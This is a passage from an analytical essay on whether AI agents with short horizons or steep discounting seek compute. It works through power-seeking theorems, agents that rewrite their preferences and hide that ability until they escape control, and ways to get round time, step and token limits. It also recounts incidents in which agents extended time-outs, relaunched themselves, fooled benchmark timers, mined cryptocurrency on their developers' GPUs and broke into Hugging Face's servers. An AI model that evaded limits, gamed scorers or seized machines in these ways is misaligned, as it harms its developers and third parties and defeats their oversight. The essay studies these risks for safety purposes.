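For every γ strictly between 0 and 1, however, they prove that going right is optimal for "most" reward functions. This means that if one takes any reward function and shuffles which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour right as favour left, while the reverse claim fails. So unlike the purchase model, their theorem has no threshold at which discounting becomes steep enough to remove the incentive. The two results are compatible because the theorem counts goals, including some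 for which the immediate rewards are equal or nearly equal, so that even a tiny concern for later rewards can decide which direction is optimal. If going right definitely reduces the immediate reward, steep discounting can make that loss outweigh the later benefit.

These results for all γ require a strict symmetry, in which one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers. The paper's more widely applicable theorems hold at γ = 1, where only long-run average reward matters, and its claim about resources is a conjecture for γ close to 1. The formal case that agents tend to accumulate resources is therefore weakest for agents that discount steeply.

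Another of their results is relevant to compute that an agent can rent at any time. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between *b* and *c*, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ), which is 1% of the range of rewards at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore loses almost nothing by not already having processors that it can get in one step.

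At lower γ the bound allows a larger difference. Suppose an agent with rented machines can move to any of nine states, while an agent without them can only stay where it is or rent the machines. Near γ = 0, the agent with machines has a POWER of 0.9 (the average of the best of nine draws) and the agent without them has 0.67. Near γ = 1, their POWER is equal. So already having compute can matter more to a short-sighted agent than to a patient one, even though the short-sighted agent will sacrifice less to get it.

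All of these theorems concern agents that act optimally, which real systems rarely do. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) extends the theory to many other ways of making decisions and finds that the tendency to seek power strengthens with the amount of power at stake. He repeats Marvin Minsky's example of a machine that turns the whole planet into computing resources to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture. That machine cares only whether it finds the proof, not when. If it discounted with a half-life of a week, rebuilding the planet would take too long to be worthwhile, but renting a data centre for the afternoon would still be worthwhile.

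### Objections to predicting behaviour from the theorems

Tarsney points out that theorems of this kind assume the goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards for each step. His own proofs drop that assumption. They use finite decision trees and allow any ranking of the final outcomes.

He constructs a choice between two kinds of control, with ten possible outcomes, to show that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. The first option lets an agent eliminate any one outcome and get one of the other nine at random. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one prefers the first option, because it guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives only an 11/12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of success instead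 of 1/9, so neither option offers more power for agents in general.

This objection applies less to compute than to most resources. Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent improve on anything it could do from another, whatever its goals, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the first position. Such an agent will also accept some small sacrifice or risk to get there. He names compute, along with money and energy, as a resource that might expand an agent's options in this way. His decision trees are finite, so the result doesn't require a long future, only that the agent can use the compute before the tree ends.

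He adds that this is an idealization, since most real choices involve trade-offs. An agent that spends an hour acquiring processors loses what it could have done in that hour, so it isn't better off in every respect. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the speed-up, the delay and the discount rate, as in the payback condition. Tarsney's other surviving case, an agent with a good chance at near-absolute power, has little relevance to small acquisitions such as renting a few machines for an afternoon.

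Thorstad objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting its options. Suppose developers add to an agent's environment a large network of connected states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave, and in every state there it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the other branches offer, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at any discount rate. If that prediction is sound, developers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. If it isn't, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do in other environments too.

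He also argues that we can learn little about any actual agent by shuffling reward functions. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a goal that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had that goal, because neither upbringing nor training sets values at random.

Both of Thorstad's objections seem right as criticisms of moving from "most reward functions" to "most agents". They rule out treating Turner and colleagues' results as evidence that an unspecified agent with, say, γ = 0.9 will probably seek compute. They weaken the case for the lorry agent much less, because that case doesn't depend on counting goals. The lorry agent's goal is known, and more processors help with it. The thresholds for discounting likewise follow from a particular payoff and delay.

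### Agents that disagree with their later selves

The calculations so far all use exponential discounting, in which each hour of delay removes the same fraction of the remaining value. An agent may discount differently, and most other forms of discounting make it change its mind as time passes.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give an example with hyperbolic discounting, where a reward *t* days away has weight 1/(1 + t). On Monday, an agent learns that it will have to choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16. The agent's preference changed because the rewards were closer, not because it had made a mistake or learned anything new.

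Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent's discounting is consistent over time exactly when the weights it uses at any later time are proportional to the weights it gave those same dates at the start. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting qualifies, a result they credit to the economist Robert Strotz. They also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses only a little, judged by its original weights.

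A fixed deadline also passes this test, but a rolling horizon, in which the agent always cares about only the next *H* steps, fails it. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can take a reward of 1/2 now or wait one step for 2/3. If it waits, it can take the 2/3 or wait again for 3/4, and so on. With a horizon of two steps, counting the present one, it always prefers to wait, so it never collects a reward. They note that game-playing programs often search a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

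Suppose an agent always cares about only the next 30 days and can double its capacity every ten days by reinvesting. Its best plan is to invest for 15.6 days and then produce. A day later, its 30-day window has moved forward by a day, so the best plan is again to invest for 15.6 days. If the agent keeps replanning without foreseeing this, it invests forever. After 90 days it has 512 times its original capacity and has produced nothing. Under a fixed 30-day deadline, it would have stopped growing at 2.9 times its original capacity. To limit accumulation, a developer therefore has to either fix the date at which the agent stops caring or, in this example, make the moving window shorter than 14.4 days.

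Hyperbolic discounting can leave the incentive to acquire compute in place, even when it is steep at first. Suppose an agent has a year of work ahead and can double its speed by stopping for ten days to acquire more compute. An exponential discounter with a half-life of one day would refuse, because the delay is longer than its half-life. A hyperbolic discounter with weights 1/(1 + t) also halves the value of results after one day, but its later weights fall much more slowly, so it wants the compute. Its best plan is to work for nine days and then stop for ten to acquire it. On the ninth day, though, its best plan is again to work for nine more days first, so it keeps postponing and never acquires the compute.

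Economists call a decision-maker sophisticated if it foresees such reversals and naive if it doesn't. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that a sophisticated AI system might be able to rewrite its own preferences, which people generally cannot do. It could replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where *m* is the time since the rewrite. Its later selves would then give each date the same weight that the original self gave it.

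In the example, the rewritten agent does stop work on day nine and get the machines. It also becomes more patient as it ages. At the time of the rewrite, a one-day delay halves a reward's value, but a hundred days later it reduces the value by only about 1%. Developers who tested the agent at the start and saw it repeatedly turn down investments could easily overestimate how long that would last.

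The agent could also leave its preferences alone and restrict what its later self can do. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, so that the later self has little choice but to follow the original plan. Unusually, this gives the agent a reason to want less compute. They think the strategy would fail if the later self faced too many unforeseen situations. They also note that an agent might not rewrite itself, for example because its developers have made rewriting impossible, or because it is waiting until it is no longer under human control so as not to reveal that it can.

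How likely this is depends on where an agent's discounting comes from. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if a utility function emerges unpredictably, it will almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting are. This is another argument from counting possibilities, and Thorstad's objection applies to it because training doesn't pick discount functions at random. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an agent's preferences to make them consistent over time.

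An exponential discounter has no comparable reason to rewrite itself, because a more patient successor would wait too long by the discounter's current rate. If developers could give an agent a steep exponential discount rate, the agent would want to keep it.

### Steep discounting and control through trade

In early online debates about AI design, some people defended steep discounting for a different reason. They expected human wishes to change over time, so people would need ways to influence machines after building them, and trade seemed to be one. A machine that discounts steeply spends what it earns instead of investing it, so it keeps needing what people can offer. A patient machine can hold out for better terms or save until it no longer needs to trade. One proposal was to make machines value something only humans can provide, even a metaphorical pat on the head, and discount it sharply.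 The machines would then have no reason to displease people now to get more approval later.

Critics thought this addressed the wrong problem. A machine much more capable than its trading partners would soon hold everything worth trading, however it discounted the future, and people would have nothing to bargain with. It might also find a way to take the rewards without earning them. On this view, developers should work on machines' goals instead of relying on being able to reward them.

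The defenders are right that an agent that discounts steeply enough doesn't reinvest, and for capacity that doubles every ten days, the required rate is not extreme. But the same agent would still rent processors that repay their cost within minutes, and it could use them to strengthen its position in the next trade. Its restraint also doesn't limit other agents. In the 90-day example, an agent that doesn't discount grows to 188 times its original size, while one with a half-life under ten days doesn't grow. If both kinds operate in the same market, the patient agents will end up with nearly all the compute.

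## Which clock the limit runs on, and whether the agent can change it

So far, the lorry agent's limit has been eight hours of clock time. Developers can also limit an agent by steps or by tokens. A step is one round of reading the latest results, deciding what to do and acting, for example by running a command. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. Extra compute is of some use to the agent under all three limits, but in different ways. As before, figures without a named source are original calculations.

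### One task under three limits

Suppose the agent takes a step every 30 seconds and uses about 500 tokens per step. In eight hours it takes 960 steps. A limit of either 2,000 steps or one million tokens would last it nearly 17 hours.

Under the eight-hour limit, anything that gets more done per hour is useful. An agent that runs ten times as fast takes 9,600 steps before the deadline. Ten copies working in parallel take the same number between them, but gain less from those steps if they have to wait for each other's results. The payback condition then determines whether the speed or the copies are worth the time it takes to get them.

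Under the step limit, an agent that runs ten times faster uses up its 2,000 steps in 1 hour and 40 minutes, but its plan is no better. The agent can, however, increase the amount of computing that each step sets off. In one step it can ask a more capable model for a plan, or launch a route-finding program on a hundred processors. If acquiring the processors takes 20 steps and they make every later step twice as productive, the acquisition breaks even after 40 steps, by the same formula that applied to hours. As with the eight-hour deadline, the limit rules out only acquisitions that improve productivity by about 1% or less.

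A step limit also lets an agent wait a long time without using many steps, if individual commands have no time limit. The agent can start the route-finding program on its single processor, wait a month and read the answer in the next step. It then has less reason to rent a hundred processors, since one processor can do the same work in a hundred times as long. But if developers cap each command at two minutes, the agent again has more reason to rent them. Over 2,000 steps, one processor can then provide at most 67 processor-hours of computing, while a hundred can provide about 6,700.

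When waiting uses few steps, a step limit restricts slow purchases less than a deadline does. Machines that take three weeks to arrive are useless to an agent with an eight-hour deadline, but an agent limited only to 2,000 steps can order them, sleep until they arrive and still have nearly all its steps left.

A token limit works much the same way. Running faster doesn't help the agent, and waiting uses almost no tokens. Copies don't help either if their tokens count towards the same million, because each copy must read the task description. More processors can still help, since a route-finding program takes the same few thousand tokens to write whether it runs on one processor or a thousand. Outside models are a bigger gap in the limit if developers don't count the tokens those models use. Suppose the agent spends 1,000 tokens on each request and its answer, and the outside model reads 500,000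 tokens of delivery records to produce the answer. The agent can then have 500 million tokens of records read within its limit of a million.

| What the agent could acquire | Eight hours | 2,000 steps | One million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | Useful | Useless | Useless |
| Parallel copies | Useful | Useful if their steps don't count | Useful if their tokens don't count |
| More processors for its programs | Useful | Useful if each program's run time is capped | Useful if each program's run time is capped |
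| Calls to an outside model | Useful if the answer comes in time | Useful | Useful if that model's tokens don't count |

Developers often combine a limit on the number of steps with a limit on time. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that thinks of machine learning research ideas, runs experiments on them and writes papers about them. It could run up to five rounds of experiments for each idea, with a time limit on each experiment. A faster machine would have let it run a larger experiment in each round, but would not have given it a sixth round.

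### Discounting by the step and by the hour

Converting the per-step discount factor γ into the clock-time rate δ requires the length of a step. If a step lasts a time τ, then

δ = −ln(γ)/τ.

With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight in about 69 steps. That is 34 minutes for an agent that takes a step every 30 seconds, and under 4 minutes for one that is ten times as fast.

Delivery times do not shrink when the agent speeds up. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can stop work to acquire machines that will make each step ten times as productive. It will accept a wait of up to 229 steps, because a reward delayed by that long keeps about a tenth of its weight. If 229 steps take the agent nearly two hours, it will accept a delivery time of one hour, but if it runs faster and they take 11 minutes, it won't. An agent that discounts per step therefore discounts the same delay more heavily when it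 thinks faster.

This is true only if steps keep passing during the wait, as they do in a simulation that advances at a fixed rate. If the agent can wait for the delivery in a single step, the wait reduces the value of its later results by 1%, whether the wait lasts an hour or a year.

Discounting by clock time rewards faster thinking. With a half-life of 34 minutes, all future steps are together worth about 100 immediate steps to an agent that takes a step every 30 seconds, and about 1,000 to one that takes a step every 3 seconds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step, they are worth 100 immediate steps to either agent. So if extra compute would only make the agent think faster, discounting by the step removes the incentive to get it, but discounting by clock time does not.

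A discount factor close to 1 can still keep an agent from investing in slow growth. At 30 seconds per step, γ = 0.99997 gives a half-life of about 8 days, so an agent whose capacity takes ten days to double won't reinvest. If the same agent takes five minutes per step, the half-life is 80 days and it reinvests heavily. Developers who choose γ without fixing the length of a step have not set how far ahead the agent plans in clock time.

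### The AI Scientist's time-out

All of these calculations assume that the limit stays as the developers set it. The best-known case of an agent trying to change its limit comes from the AI Scientist, which in 2024 ran on models much weaker than today's. A coding assistant inside the system edited an experiment script, which the system then ran. If the run failed or took too long, the system sent the error back to the assistant, which had up to four more attempts to fix the code.

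Lu and colleagues report that when experiments ran over the time limit, the assistant sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour co-written by two of the system's developers, says the change was from two hours to four. Lu and colleagues also describe another run in which the assistant wrote code that made the script launch itself again, and the processes multiplied until someone intervened.

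Sakana AI, the company behind the system, listed both incidents as "bloopers" and wrote that the system had tried to modify its own code. The blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* presented them as a small, harmless example of instrumental convergence: "More compute, more storage, more copies of itself."

Commenters on the post disagreed. One compared the company's screenshots with its released code and concluded that the time-out had apparently been inside the experiment script, the file the assistant had been asked to edit. The released instructions did not tell the assistant to leave the time-out alone. The commenter also thought a confusing prompt explained the relaunching. The prompt said that "we will run" a command after each change, and the assistant may have taken this to mean that its own code should run the command.

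This is a reconstruction, since the screenshots seem to come from an earlier, unreleased version of the code. The developers' accounts also differ. Dharna and colleagues describe a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running untrusted code) with fixed limits, whereas the 2024 paper says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing".

The commenters' reading still seems more likely. The system presented the time-out to the assistant as an error to fix, and a longer time-out does fix it. The incident is therefore weak evidence that the models of 2024 sought compute for its usefulness. Another commenter compared the assistant to a junior engineer who raises a time-out to get a failing test to pass, but added that the behaviour was concerning whatever the reason. That seems right if a time limit is meant as a safeguard. If the edit had taken effect, one small change to a file would have given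 the experiment twice as much processor time.

Whether an agent has a reason to move its deadline depends on whether its goal is tied to a fixed time or to the end of the run. If the lorry agent wants the best plan it can have at 4 p.m., because the lorries leave then, extending the run until midnight gains it nothing. If it wants the best plan it can have when the run ends, extending the run helps it as much as a faster machine would.

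An agent that can extend its run can wait longer for additional compute. For a tenfold speed-up, extending the limit from eight hours to sixteen raises the longest delay it should accept from 7.2 hours to 14.4. Separately, an agent may be wrong about how much time it has left.

### Hiding work from a timer

There is more evidence about clocks that measure how fast an agent's programs run. These clocks determine a score rather than a deadline, but an agent that can make a timer give a false reading could also get around a limit that relies on it.

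One way an agent can change the clock is to edit the timer. In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), an agent had to make a program run four times as fast. It read the script that would measure the speed, reasoned that changing the script would be simpler and more reliable than rewriting the program, and edited the script. The script then reported a speed-up of 5.1 times, of which 4.7 came from the edits. This single case doesn't show how often agents do this.

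Developers can prevent such edits by making the script read-only, but an agent may still be able to do the work where the timer doesn't register it. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write faster GPU programs. In the initial set-up, 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) exploited a gap in how the test measured running time, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18 times. Training reinforced the use of the gap because it rewarded measured speed.

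Agents have done the same thing outside training. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another test of GPU programming, reports programs that delayed their calculations until the check for correct answers, after the timing had ended. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) that Anthropic released for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, describes a similar case. The model had to speed up the training of a language model, and it moved the relevant computation into an untimed part of the program so that the timed part only had to look up the result.

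In these last three cases the timer worked as designed, but the agents gained from computation it didn't cover. Similarly, an agent with a token limit benefits from computation the limit doesn't count when it has an outside model do its reading. But calling another model may be legitimate, and developers may even encourage it, so they are less likely to notice that the limit no longer restricts much.

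### When a limit binds

A limit binds if it covers every resource that matters for the task and if developers enforce it somewhere the agent cannot write.

The second requirement is mostly ordinary engineering. In the released version of the AI Scientist, the time-out sits in a separate program that the coding assistant apparently cannot change. *CANN Bench* (2026), a test in which agents write programs for AI chips, protects its timing code while it installs and runs each submission, and rejects the run if the timing can no longer be trusted. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the AI Scientist, strongly recommends strict sandboxing, including limits on internet access, storage and processes. The 2024 paper's suggestions did not mention a limit on processes, which would have contained the script that kept relaunching itself.

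Covering every resource is harder, because developers have to think of the resources first. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal, but withheld the capacitors that normally set the timing in such a circuit. The search found a circuit that scored nearly perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The researchers had controlled which parts the circuit could use, but had not thought of the radio signals in the laboratory air.

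Agents have also found uncounted help in other programs. In the same collection, agents trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II learned to leave the combat area. This made the game's built-in AI intervene, so the agents earned high rewards without learning to fight. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. This was more reliable than asking the agents not to use it, but it was possible only because the researchers controlled the whole game.

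Developers rarely control everything an agent with internet access can reach. Stopping the lorry agent's program after eight hours doesn't stop machines it has rented elsewhere, and those machines could keep improving the plan. Developers can count the tokens the agent uses from outside models if its calls pass through the developers' systems, but not if it makes the calls from a rented machine. To enforce the limit in these cases, developers would have to control the agent's network access, its accounts and the programs it can start. With that much control, they could cap the agent's compute directly, and the cap would work however far ahead the agent's goal extends.

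## Early and hasty acquisition by agents with short horizons

Suppose the lorry agent can't change its eight-hour limit, and nothing after the eighth hour counts towards its goal. The agent still has reason to rent processors, because they repay their cost within minutes. But it can't be as patient or as careful as an agent with a year ahead of it, and this affects how it gets the processors.

### Why an agent in a hurry may not ask

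Suppose an agent has eight hours to work, produces one unit an hour, and can rent a tenfold speed-up that arrives five minutes after it is ordered. The agent keeps working while it waits. It produces 79 units by the deadline if it orders at the start, 43 if it orders after four hours, and 16 if it orders after seven, so it loses nine units for every hour it delays. An agent with a year of work ahead also loses nine units an hour, but that is about 0.01% of its total output, so it can wait for a cheaper or safer offer. A short horizon therefore favours acquiring resources early, while there is still time to use them.

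It also favours fast ways of getting machines over slow ones. The table compares an agent that keeps its single processor with three ways of becoming ten times as fast:

- Earning the money for the machines takes three days, during which the agent does no other work.
- Asking the developers for approval takes four hours, and the agent works at its old speed until they answer.
- Taking someone else's machines takes five minutes, but the owner notices after two days and the developers then stop the run.

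| Choice | Output in eight hours | Output in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one processor | 8 | 8,760 |
| Earn the money first | 0 | 86,880 |
| Ask for approval | 44 | 87,564 |
| Take machines without asking | 79 | 479 |

Taking the machines is the worst choice for the agent with a year, because it loses almost all of that year, but the best choice for the agent with eight hours, because the owner notices too late to affect it. Here, the shorter horizon makes theft more attractive. An agent that objects to stealing might still ask, but its deadline gives it no reason to.

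Developers can change the ranking. If they answered requests within ten minutes, the eight-hour agent would lose less than 1% of its output by asking. If they reliably caught the theft and stopped the run within about four and a half hours, asking would be better even with a four-hour wait.

### Costs that arrive after the end

A cloud provider that bills monthly sends its invoice long after the eight hours are over, and the agent gains nothing by switching off its rented machines when it finishes. At the H100 prices that IntuitionLabs lists, leaving a hundred GPUs running over a 60-hour weekend would cost the developers about $9,000 to $42,000 but would not make the agent's delivery plan any worse.

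Punishment has the same weakness. Developers who discover a theft the next morning can retrain the model, but an agent that cares only about its eight hours has no reason to avoid retraining. Alex Mallen's essay for Redwood Research, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, discusses AI systems whose main motive is to do well in training and evaluation. Mallen expects many of them to be too short-sighted to care whether anyone eventually catches them, at least until developers train them to care.

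Hiding also takes time, and much of it is pointless for an agent with a short horizon. If the eight-hour agent spent two hours covering its tracks, it would give up about 20 of its 79 units, which is worthwhile only if someone would otherwise catch it before the deadline. We should therefore expect such an agent to hide from checks that can affect its current score and ignore the others.

### No later opportunity

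An agent with long-term goals can hold back now because it expects a better opportunity later. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) contrasts two kinds of model that both perform well in training. A schemer does so to gain power later, while an on-episode reward seeker wants only high reward on the current episode. A schemer might leave a few unguarded processors alone today, since getting caught could ruin a far better chance next year. The reward seeker has no reason to wait, because the current episode is, as Mallen puts it in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, "its only chance of grabbing power to pursue its goals".

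A reward seeker may want control of the process that assigns its reward more than it wants compute. Carlsmith expects such a model to try to seize that control if this would increase its reward on the episode. If the lorry agent were a reward seeker and could overwrite its own score, it could stop looking for routes. Mallen adds that it would do this even if its visible score stayed low, as long as the number used in training went up.

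An on-episode reward seeker may have a strong reason to break into the computer where its score is recorded, but little reason to acquire more computers. Setting the score to its maximum takes almost no processing power. The agent only needs access to one particular machine, whose speed doesn't matter. More processors might help it get in, or guard the score until the episode ends, but they can't raise a score that is already at its maximum.

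An agent with only one chance at its job has the most reason to risk taking machines when it expects to fail. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of success and otherwise ends the run. An agent with a 90% chance of finishing its job honestly would be foolish to try, but one that can't finish with the compute it has would raise its chance from zero to 5%. Mallen therefore expects short-sighted models to make some brazen attempts to rescue failing runs. These attempts would come late, after honest work had failed, so a short horizon doesn't always lead to early acquisition.

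### What a short horizon rules out

However, a short horizon also removes the incentive for the projects that worry people most. Carlsmith imagines a case in which no AI system could seize power, or even control of its own reward, for at least six months. A reward seeker with a shorter episode would then have no reason to prepare for such a takeover or help with one. If reporting earned reward, it would have reason to report evidence that other AI systems were planning one. A short horizon can also remove the incentive for slow accumulation. An agent with two weeks left, whose capacity would double every ten days if it reinvested, does best never to reinvest.

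The number of actions an agent can take before it is rewarded also matters. Mallen notes that an agent rewarded after building one small training exercise probably cannot take control of anything important first. This is less reassuring if the agent regards months of work as a single episode.

Short-term goals also tend to be more modest. Carlsmith compares a model whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible across all of time with one whose goal is to make between three and five by 5 p.m. today. The second can achieve more than 99% of its goal without harming anyone. But he warns that even a goal like solving a maths problem correctly could lead a powerful enough system to use enormous computing resources to check its answer repeatedly. A deadline limits how long the system can keep checking, but not how many processors it uses.

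Hasty attempts should be easier to notice, because the agent has little time to study its surroundings and little reason to hide from anyone who will look only after the deadline. Developers can exploit this with what Carlsmith and Mallen call honest tests. For example, developers might truthfully tell a model that it controls its own reward in a sealed-off environment, then watch what it does. A reward seeker should take the reward, even if it expects developers to withdraw it afterwards. A schemer might pass up the reward to protect its later chances. The test fails if the model doesn't believe the offer.

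Mallen worries that developers under competitive pressure will train against whatever bad behaviour they observe. This could teach a model to stop believing honest tests, or favour a model that is willing to wait. The developers would then have removed the visible attempts but left the motive, perhaps with a longer horizon.

### When agents get faster

An eight-hour horizon will still rule out slow physical projects, such as building a chip factory, however fast the agent is. But as agents get faster, they can complete more of the acquisitions that happen entirely on computers within those eight hours.

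Detection may not keep pace with faster agents. If people need a day to investigate an alert, a crude attempt that once took a week and now takes an hour will succeed before they react. They will still discover it, which helps them with the next model, but too late to protect the machines this one used. So when an agent can reach compute over a network, greater speed is probably more a reason to worry about hasty attempts than to rely on noticing them. Automated systems that cut off suspicious activity within minutes would partly offset the agent's speed.

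Mallen thinks that sufficiently capable reward seekers would eventually take control by force, since force would be the most reliable way to secure even a modest goal. An earlier danger is that a model starts running copies of itself on its developers' computers without their oversight, perhaps only to explore. It would then have unmonitored compute to think with and a violation to hide, which Mallen suspects would often lead to more ambitious plans. If this speculation is right, a small acquisition made for short-term reasons could lengthen the model's time horizon.

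### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

In a widely discussed case, an AI agent called ROME misused processors. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba built ROME for programming and other computer tasks. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning during reinforcement learning. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn digital coins.

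The team first suspected a faulty configuration or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted the agent to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

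The published account doesn't show that these behaviours helped the agent towards any goal, although the team's term for them, "instrumental side effects", suggests that they did. The team reports no improvement on any task, quotes none of the agent's reasoning, and doesn't say how many GPUs the agent used, for how long, or whether it earned anything.

Mining cryptocurrency would be an odd way for an agent to get more compute, because it uses compute to earn money. A GPU is unlikely to earn much more by mining than it costs to rent, since people would otherwise rent GPUs and mine until the profit disappeared. An agent that wanted compute for its task would do better to use the GPUs directly. To gain from mining within the episode, it would have to sell the coins, rent other machines and use them before the episode ended. According to the report, collecting an agent's attempts in this kind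 of training may take hundreds of seconds, which leaves almost no time for such a plan.

Undirected exploration seems a more likely explanation. Reinforcement learning makes an agent try many actions, and a language model's training data probably includes a good deal of text about mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines. If mining had reliably raised the agent's reward, training should have made it steadily more common, but the team describes violations that came and went with no clear pattern over time. Nothing in the account suggests a lasting desire for money, though that is also possible.

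ROME is therefore poor evidence that short-horizon agents seek compute, though it shows an agent diverting processors at its developers' expense. The episode boundary did not protect the team, because the higher running costs and legal risk fell on them and did not reduce the agent's reward. The case also supports the view that such behaviour is easy to notice, although the team learned of it from a firewall rather than from its training measurements, and a developer without a similar firewall might have missed it.

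### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

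OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents.

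OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that between 10 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys for its systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems.

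#### What the agents wanted

According to Wijk and colleagues, the main motive for the attack was to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents don't seem to have wanted the servers for their processing power. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but believed that the scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained that way. The scorer didn't exist in the form they imagined, and they could have passed by submitting the flags.

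The agents also took over a container (a walled-off workspace on a shared machine) that another organisation had rented from the cloud company Modal. They wanted it mainly for internet access, and the uses OpenAI lists are all of this kind, such as forwarding requests and publishing results. So the agents apparently had little interest in the computing power of the dozens of computers they took over.

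The agents did gain a great deal of compute within hours, without renting any machines, by drawing on each other's budgets. About ten hours after setting up the main message board, one agent met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It handed over its notes because the newcomer could continue the research for longer. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which used their own budgets to do the work. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

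#### Signs of a short horizon

Some of the agents' behaviour is consistent with a short horizon. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed clear interest in tampering with those records. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not the people who might read the records later. Organisers on the message board also looked for agents that had little budget left, and so little to lose, and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks.

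But an agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to volunteer. Some agents set up programs to send information to the group after their own runs had ended. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers", which OpenAI suspects came from training that rewarded agents for working together. These agents were not pure on-episode reward seekers, so we can't infer from the incident exactly how such a model would behave.

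The timing also fits desperation better than front-loading. The agent that set up the main board asked for help only after concluding that its task was impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. This favours short limits, at least for agents with impossible tasks, because longer reasoning gave them more time to run out of honest ideas. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agents' horizon, because a larger budget also gave them more time to find the board.

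Instructions also seem to have mattered. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the software and instructions it uses for its public products, the models' tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. Neither change affected how far ahead the models' goals extended.

#### Visible, but not stopped

The attack was noisy. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and said most of them failed. OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought down a shared service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

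The hasty attack was easy to notice, as predicted, but that didn't protect Hugging Face. The attack slowed mostly because a large share of the agents, including all its main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. The investigators don't know why they stopped. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

A strict eight-hour limit might have interrupted the spread through Hugging Face's systems, which took nearly 13 hours, but it would not have prevented the first break-in. It would also give little protection against faster agents. If waiting for other computers took up half of those 13 hours, an agent slightly more than four times as fast could spread as far in eight.

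Ending every run on time would also leave in place anything the agents had stored elsewhere. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store, and used them to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. If each agent can use what the last one left, a series of agents with short runs can build up access over weeks without any one of them having to plan that far ahead.

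## Where an episode ends, in training and in the agent's beliefs

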